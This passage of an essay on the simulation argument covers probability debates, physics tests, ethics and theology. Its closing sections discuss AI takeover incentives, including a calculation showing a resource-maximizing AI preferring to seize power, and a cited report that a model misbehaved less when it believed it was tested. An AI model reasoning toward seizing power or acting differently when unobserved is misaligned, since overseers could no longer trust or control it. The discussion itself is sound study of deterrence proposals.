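The proof compares three possibilities: there are no simulations and I am unsimulated, there are many simulations and I am unsimulated, or there are many simulations and I am simulated. It assumes that the first is nine times as likely as the second. The indifference principle makes the third 100 times as likely as the second. The weights are therefore 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that I am simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

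Kipping's method gives a very different answer with similar numbers. Suppose your credence in many simulations is 10% *before* you assume anything about your own status. Your credence in being simulated is then 0.1 × 100/101, or just under 10%. Both calculations are valid, but in Thomas's the 10% is your credence on the assumption that you are unsimulated, and your overall credence in many simulations ends up at about 92%.

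So the question is whether it is reasonable to keep the 10% probability of many simulations if you suppose you are unsimulated. Thomas thinks that ordinary evidence about technology and human motives settles that probability. But if there are many simulations, hardly anyone is unsimulated. Learning that you are unsimulated would then be strong evidence that there are few or no simulations, and Kipping's method would cut the 10% to about 0.1%. Thomas's weights of 9, 100 and 1 are exactly those the self-indication assumption would produce from a prior of 10%, so readers who reject that assumption also have reason to doubt his premise.

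Thomas worries more about which people to count. If the description of them includes nearly everything you know, few simulated people will fit it and the expected ratio will fall. If the description is very general, it may leave out evidence that you are unsimulated. For instance, you may know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while a typical simulation contains a small inhabited region that only looks vast and mostly lifeless from inside. He tentatively offers several replies, including that your evidence may cover only how things appear. An extremely high expected ratio would also keep the odds that you are simulated high unless the omitted evidence were very strong.

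### The case for a very low number

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, rejects indifference altogether. He thinks sceptical scenarios deserve negligible credence before we look at any evidence. Our observations don't rule out that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, but nobody should take that possibility seriously. A simulation in which tables and trees are unreal would be a similar case of massive deception. Even if Chalmers is right that simulated tables are real, Schwarz objects to the extra, hidden layer of reality, which he compares to undetectable angels in a café.

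Schwarz adds that his experiences are rich and coherent, while most programs that could generate experiences would produce fragmented, chaotic ones. He says we can't assume in advance that anyone is running the simulations, let alone someone who wants them to be coherent.

Schwarz's argument against indifference uses Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of matter. Suppose our best physics implied that most beings with your experiences were Boltzmann brains. If you concluded that you were one, you would have no reason to trust the physics, because you would never have observed the world it describes. He keeps the physics and gives up indifference. He thinks the simulation argument fails in the same way.

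The comparison is weaker for ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants have coherent experiences and observe much the same physics as the original people. Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right about tables and trees, the simulation argument may not undermine itself. He then relies on the bare claim that rationality requires low credence in hidden layers. This claim is a defensible starting point, but someone who thinks civilizations often create such layers will find it hard to accept.

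Another of his objections applies to careless versions of the argument. If our descendants create the simulated people, those people live in the future, and we know that we don't. None of them would see exactly what you see either, down to the books on your shelf. So if the world is as we ordinarily picture it, you can tell that you aren't one of them.

The argument doesn't need that picture. If a civilization like ours could well go on to run vast numbers of simulations, then an earlier civilization could already have done so, and one of its simulated people could have your bookshelf. That possibility fits everything you observe, and in it you are simulated. How much credence it deserves compared with the ordinary picture depends on your priors about worlds with a similar structure. Counting the simulated people in the ordinary picture doesn't settle the question, which is the real disagreement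 between Schwarz and the argument's defenders.

### What happens to the argument in public

In 2016 Elon Musk said the chance that we are in base reality was one in billions. Kipping points out that anyone who gives such a figure tacitly discounts the first two alternatives. The figure follows only if one is already almost certain that civilizations mature and run simulations.

By October 2026 Musk's figure was 50%. According to Rockweew (2026), *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma simulação*, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders* that he had eaten dinner with a physicist who said 0% and a computer scientist who said 100%, so perhaps he should settle on the midpoint. Its closeness to Kipping's result is a coincidence.

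Scientists also drop the first two alternatives. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) say in the main text that Bostrom's reasoning makes it "far more likely" that you are simulated, and they put the three alternatives in a footnote.

Bostrom has suggested that someone like Musk might have an extra reason to think he is simulated. Simulators may be more interested in historically important people than in ordinary ones, and may run partial simulations in which only a few such people are conscious. Famous people would then make up an unusually large share of simulated minds. Bostrom calls this reasoning murky, and it doesn't apply if simulators mostly run whole histories, in which famous people are simulated along with billions of others.

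### Tests from physics

Physicists have looked for evidence that would bypass all these priors. They simulate particles on a lattice of evenly spaced points, and in 2014 Beane and colleagues proposed a test for whether our universe runs on such a lattice. If it did, space would not be quite the same in every direction. Vidal and colleagues explain how this might show up in cosmic rays. Protons with energies above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation that fills space, which limits the energies we should see in protons from far away. On a lattice, that limit would vary with a proton's direction relative to the lattice's axes.

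If astronomers found no such variation, they could exclude only a simulation that used a simple lattice with fairly wide spacing. As Bostrom notes, Beane and colleagues acknowledge that physicists already use improved methods that remove this kind of artefact. He also thinks it would be absurdly wasteful to cover the observable universe with a uniform lattice. Finding the variation would be more interesting, but it might mean only that space itself is grainy.

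Ringel and Kovrizhin argued in 2017 that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some news reports took this as proof that we aren't simulated. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the appearances without computing the underlying physics.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that the energy requirements make it nearly impossible for us to live in a simulation run in a universe like ours. He considered simulations of the whole visible universe, of the Earth alone, and of a coarser Earth that would still match observations of high-energy neutrinos. Bostrom dismisses the paper because he says it assumes that a simulation must be fully comprehensive. That is a little unfair, since the third simulation is coarser, but even there the computer has to work out what the neutrinos do, while Bostrom's simulators would only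 have to alter the detector readings.

Vazza's limits also assume that the simulators' physics resembles ours. For this reason, Kipping thinks physical arguments can't refute the simulation hypothesis, but he adds that they show we can't take the possibility of such simulations for granted. If we are in base reality, limits on computing apply directly to what our descendants could do.

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping claim, that the universe is definitely not a simulation. They treat a complete theory of physics as a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They infer that reality must contain something that no algorithm can capture.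 Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that it could not reproduce our universe.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a process without proving every truth about it. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can still compute each next step. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that can't continue without solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found one.

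So Gödel's work does not show that simulation is impossible. Even if some of our physics turned out to be uncomputable, this would rule out only simulations that reproduce it in full, and Bostrom's simulators need only reproduce how things appear to the people inside. Faizal and colleagues also draw on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths no algorithm can reach. If that were correct, no computer could fully simulate a human brain, and ancestor simulations of the kind Bostrom describes would be impossible. But Faizal and colleagues adopt this claim without proving it.

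## Deciding what follows for conduct, ethics, religion and AI

### How to live

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that you are simulated. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that this should affect how you act, because your decisions should take account of every world you might be living in. By "should" he means only what serves ordinary human wants, such as living long, avoiding pain and being well thought of.

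Hanson guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people run simulations today. Some would be doing research, but he suspects most would want entertainment. If every simulation reproduced all of history, including the future, he thinks hardly anything would follow. His advice rests on the possibility of simulations that need less computing power because they cover only a short time and a small group of people. He imagines one that lets a guest from the future attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulated people there will never retire, so they needn't save for retirement, and they can't help the poor in Ethiopia because the simulation doesn't include it. If they want to go on existing, Hanson's advice is to keep the guest amused and discourage anyone from leaving the building.

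We don't know anything that specific about our own situation, but Hanson thinks such possibilities push our decisions in the same direction on average. He argues that simulations may end early, so you should live more for today. People far away may be crude fakes, so you should care less about them. Simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own past, so you should want your world to look likely to become rich. They may also remove people who bore them, so you should be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep famous people interested in you, since simulators may be playing those people. And they may reward or punish people, so you should live a life they would praise.

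In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, Hal Finney told Hanson that the paper contained 21 "if"s and that everything depended on what the simulators want. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly cancel or outweigh them. To a first approximation, he says, we should do what we would do anyway, such as brushing our teeth and being kind to people and animals. He told New Scientist in 2002 that anyone who started to change their life over this would be "a mad loony".

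Some of Hanson's advice conflicts. He suggests being outrageous and violent to entertain the simulators, but also being praiseworthy in case they are moralists.

The advice to care less about others has the most troubling consequences, and it depends on a large share of simulated people living in small simulations. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if these were about 100 billion times as numerous as full ancestor simulations. Small simulations need less computing power, which is partly why Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, expect one-person simulations to be among the most common. But if simulating brains takes most of the computing power, a given amount of it produces about as many conscious people in small simulations as in full ones.

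Suppose a tenth of simulated people live among fake people who have no experiences. If you think there is a 30% chance that you are simulated, you should then think there is about a 3% chance that a stranger has no experiences, which is a poor reason to stop giving to charity.

### The risk of shutdown

If we are in a simulation, the computing power needed to run us may matter more to the simulators than how entertaining we are. All of that power comes from base reality. A planet-sized computer performs as many operations in one second as it would take to simulate about 67,000 complete human histories. If we built such a computer inside a simulation, and the simulators had to reproduce its work faithfully, it would soon require far more operations than simulating everyone who has ever lived here.

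Bostrom concludes that if simulating even one posthuman civilization would take too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. The simulators might instead limit our computing power, or end the simulation without ending the lives of the people in it.

Turchin and colleagues think most of the likeliest kinds of simulation would end within a few hundred years, except those built to resurrect the dead. Such estimates, like Hanson's advice, depend on guesses about the simulators' purposes. The risk also grows with the number of levels of simulation because, as IEET's *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near* points out, a shutdown at any level between us and base reality would end our world too. With ten such levels and an independent 1% risk at each, the total risk is nearly 10%.

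The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that we should refrain from running ancestor simulations. In his main example, a computer scientist, Margaret, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, it terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program. Margaret can't tell whether she is simulated. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is in base reality and −1 if she is simulated, because running it would then kill her. Not running it has a value of 0 either way.

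If Margaret runs the program, the original Margaret probably did too, because she had the same reasons. There are then millions of simulated Margarets and one original, so the expected value of running it is close to −1. If she refuses, the original probably refused as well, in which case nobody simulated her and she is safe. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what you should expect given that you perform it.

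Causal decision theory considers only what an act would cause, and its advice here is unstable. The more confident Margaret is that she will refuse, the more confident she should be that she is in base reality, where running the program is harmless. But if she leans towards running it, she gains evidence that doing so would kill her.

We can't be sure that our simulators, if we have any, would terminate us for running simulations, but Greene thinks a small chance is reason enough not to run them. Similarly, if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the world, only extreme benefits could have justified going ahead. The simulators could remove our wish to run simulations instead of ending our simulation, but that would spoil any research into how history might have gone.

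One objection is that all advanced computing uses the simulators' resources. Greene replies that other uses need a limited and predictable amount, while simulations within simulations could multiply without bound. This reply seems mistaken, because a computer can't perform more operations than its hardware allows, however many layers of simulation it runs. If simulators would shut us down for using too many resources, a planet-sized computer is dangerous even if we use it only to forecast the weather.

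Greene also opposes experiments to find out whether we are simulated, such as the search for signs of a lattice in cosmic rays. He compares them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Finding nothing unusual could never show that we are not simulated. Proof that we are could change our history so much that it would no longer help the researchers running the simulation understand, say, what caused the First World War, and they might then end it.

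Philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because people in base reality would think of them too. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) adds that the simulators have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves, so they would expect us to wonder too.

Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run an experiment that could settle whether we live in a simulation, but he doubts that we could design one, because the simulators could fake the results. Instead of shutting the simulation down, simulators who can edit memories or rewind it could also erase a discovery that the original people never made, which would make the simulation a more accurate record of history.

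### Whether fear of shutdown would stop everyone

If Greene is right, every civilization that might be simulated has a reason not to run ancestor simulations. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses this to support the second alternative, that almost no posthuman civilizations run them. Harris argues that the risk remains even if a civilization doubts that its own simulation would overload the computers in base reality, because the people it simulates might run simulations of their own, and one of those could do so. The simulators might also shut down any simulation that starts running others, to protect themselves.

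Harris considers the objection that humans have been reckless about climate change and nuclear weapons. He replies that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country can gain by doing what is bad for everyone. Each civilization, however, has a selfish reason not to run ancestor simulations, whatever other civilizations do.

Bostrom answers that even very rare exceptions would defeat the argument. Some civilizations might value simulations more than their own safety, and some individuals might run them against everyone else's interests. Under the formula, most people could be simulated even if 99% of posthuman civilizations ran no simulations, as long as the rest ran enough.

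Harris's argument also becomes weaker as more civilizations follow it. If almost all of them abstained from running simulations, almost everyone would be in base reality, and a civilization that knew this would have little to fear from running one.

The risk of shutdown also affects which alternative we should hope for. Bostrom says we may hope that the third is true, because that would make the first less likely, and the first means that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman. But if simulators tend to end simulations before the people in them become posthuman, being simulated doesn't improve our prospects. We should then hope for the second, since civilizations could become posthuman without running ancestor simulations. Bostrom (2001) had already preferred the second in a mailing-list reply to Hanson, because he thought simulators would often end simulations that came to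 need a lot of resources.

### Whether running a simulation would be wrong

A faithful ancestor simulation would contain every plague, famine and massacre in our past, with conscious victims. At the speed given above, a planet-sized computer would produce more than six quadrillion human lives each second. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls harm to conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime". One of his examples is an AI that simulates people in detail to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. Greene mentions a proposal to study criminal sentencing by simulation, and asks the reader to imagine an advanced version with jails.

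Bostrom doesn't think it's obvious that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think our own existence is very valuable. Simulators could add that their people would otherwise never have lived, and that many have lives worth living. This is a reasonable defence of creating people, but it does not justify repeating the Black Death if the simulators could have left it out.

A moral ban on simulating people like us would make the second alternative true only if it were almost universal and reliably enforced, because the exceptions that defeat Harris's argument would also defeat a ban. Turchin and colleagues add that aliens could run such simulations, so agreement among our descendants would not be enough.

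A narrower ban would also work. If almost all civilizations allowed only simulations without serious suffering, few simulated people would have lives like ours, and a bad toothache would be evidence that you are in base reality. But this ban would need to be as widespread as the broader one.

Posthumans might also lose interest in running ancestor simulations. Bostrom suggests that they might learn almost nothing from them, and that they could get pleasure much more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. A loss of interest seems more likely than a ban to lead to the second alternative, because nobody would have to enforce it.

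### Simulators as gods

Simulators would resemble gods. They would have made our world and be far more intelligent than us, and they could watch everything that happens here and suspend our physical laws. They could also give us an afterlife by continuing our lives in another simulation or at their own level of reality. Bostrom recalls a lifelong atheist who called the simulation argument the best argument for God's existence he had heard and immediately became an agnostic.

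Simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world. They would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful, and nothing in the simulation argument implies that they are good. They might themselves be simulated, or an infinite God might have created them. The simulation hypothesis therefore neither implies nor rules out the God of the major theistic religions.

Bostrom also speculates that an ethics could arise across the levels of simulation. If nobody can be sure of being in base reality, even the people who are there have some reason to behave well, in case simulators are judging them. Knowing this gives everyone else more reason to behave well. However, this works only if people expect simulators to reward good behaviour, and the simulators Hanson describes might prefer people who are entertaining, even if they behave badly.

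The simulation hypothesis may also help theists explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow natural evils such as earthquakes and malaria. One traditional explanation of evil is that free will is valuable enough for God to allow people to misuse it, but earthquakes don't seem to result from anyone's choices. The philosopher Barry Dainton, who had already discussed the problem of evil in *Innocence Lost* (2002), proposed in 2020 that simulators might have chosen the earthquakes in our world. God would have given the simulators free will for the same reason God gave it to us, and the base reality that God created might contain no natural evil.

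Dustin Crummett argued in 2021 that this solution avoids several problems with older attempts to trace natural evil to someone's free choice. One older attempt blames demons, but Bostrom notes that there is not much evidence for them. The simulation argument gives at least some independent reason to believe in simulators.

However, the solution fits poorly with *ancestor* simulations. If the simulators are re-creating their own past, their ancestors also suffered from earthquakes and malaria, and that suffering still needs explaining. For the solution to work, simulators at some level must have added natural evils that their own world never had, but Bostrom considers the simulation argument less secure for simulated people whose world is very different from their simulators'. The solution also leaves open the older question of why God would let a few simulators use their freedom to hurt billions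 of people.

### AI that thinks it may be simulated

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also describes "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be simulated behaves in ways it expects its simulators to reward. This could restrain the AI even if there are no simulators.

Whether an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation would cooperate with humans depends on its goals. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for cooperating and delete it if it tries to seize power. In the remaining 10% of cases, it could seize power successfully and would get nothing by cooperating. If it has a modest goal that the simulators can fully satisfy, cooperating gives it a 90% chance of success and seizing power only 10%. But if it wants as many resources as possible, and the real universe offers a million times more than the simulators would give it, seizing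 power is worth 100,000 times the simulators' reward on average, while cooperating is worth 0.9 times that reward.

Anthropic capture would also have little effect on an AI that cares only about base reality, unless the AI expects the simulators to reward it there. It would have no effect on an AI that is certain it isn't simulated.

There is some evidence that an AI's beliefs about its situation affect its behaviour. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, cites stress tests in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. But an AI has a much better idea of what developers want from a safety test than of what the makers of a universe would want, so Finney's objection to Hanson applies here too.

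Habdank's proposal, Simulation Theology, is to teach an AI that our universe is a simulation that exists to train a network on human lives, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. In this worldview, the AI contributes nothing to the training, and its existence ends when the simulation does. If it harmed people, coerced them or made their lives uniform, it would spoil the training data and might lead the simulator to end the simulation. Deception would be useless because the simulator sees everything.

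Let p be the AI's credence in this worldview, q the probability that a harmful plan would trigger intervention or shutdown, L the value it places on the simulation continuing, and G its expected gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

p × q × L > G

If p and q are both 0.1 and L is 1,000, the left side is 10, so a plan with an expected gain of 5 isn't worth the risk. Habdank hopes the AI would be cautious because it couldn't tell how much harm the simulator tolerates.

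The deterrent disappears if p falls to zero. Habdank chose the worldview's main claims because they would be useful, without evidence that they are true. He would tell the AI that the worldview is an unproven hypothesis that people constructed, which is honest but may lower p. A capable AI could also think of other purposes for a simulation. Turchin and colleagues consider simulations of how the first human-level AI arose to be among the most likely kinds, and in those the simulators might be more interested in the AI than in humanity.

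Habdank reports no results, because nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One would be trained on the full worldview. Others would be trained only on the claim that they are being watched, on an equally elaborate but irrelevant cosmology, or on the same commitments written as plain rules. If the plain rules work as well, he says, developers should use those instead.

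### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues more broadly for building AI that respects more powerful beings. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever's preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. The host might include simulators, advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs or gods. He thinks this host probably exists, partly because of the simulation argument and partly because the universe may be infinite.

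Members of the host might develop common norms by dealing with one another, or by predicting one another's choices when they can't communicate. Bostrom argues that we would have prudential reasons to respect these norms, since the host may affect what happens to us. We might have moral reasons too. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The host may also understand morality better than we do. Bostrom concludes that we should design any superintelligence to be cooperative and to respect the host's norms, even where they differ from our own.

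Bostrom adds that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because it could work out the norms and act on them better than we can. The host might therefore dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build it. Bostrom worries more about a global moratorium, which could become permanent, than about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures. But he accepts that the host would not want a hostile superintelligence, and he is unsure whether building superintelligence sooner would make it more or less acceptable to the host.

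The main difficulty is that we don't know what the host's norms are, or whether there are any. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might be in conflict or have unrelated aims. Their power alone also doesn't make their wishes morally binding. And someone who claims to know what the host wants could use that claim to justify almost anything, including serious harm to humans.

The prudential argument also requires less of designers than it first seems to. As Bostrom notes, a superintelligence would presumably recognize any prudential reasons to comply with the host's norms and act on them without special training. It might need built-in moral motivation to act on the moral reasons, but those reasons are harder to establish while we don't know what the norms require.
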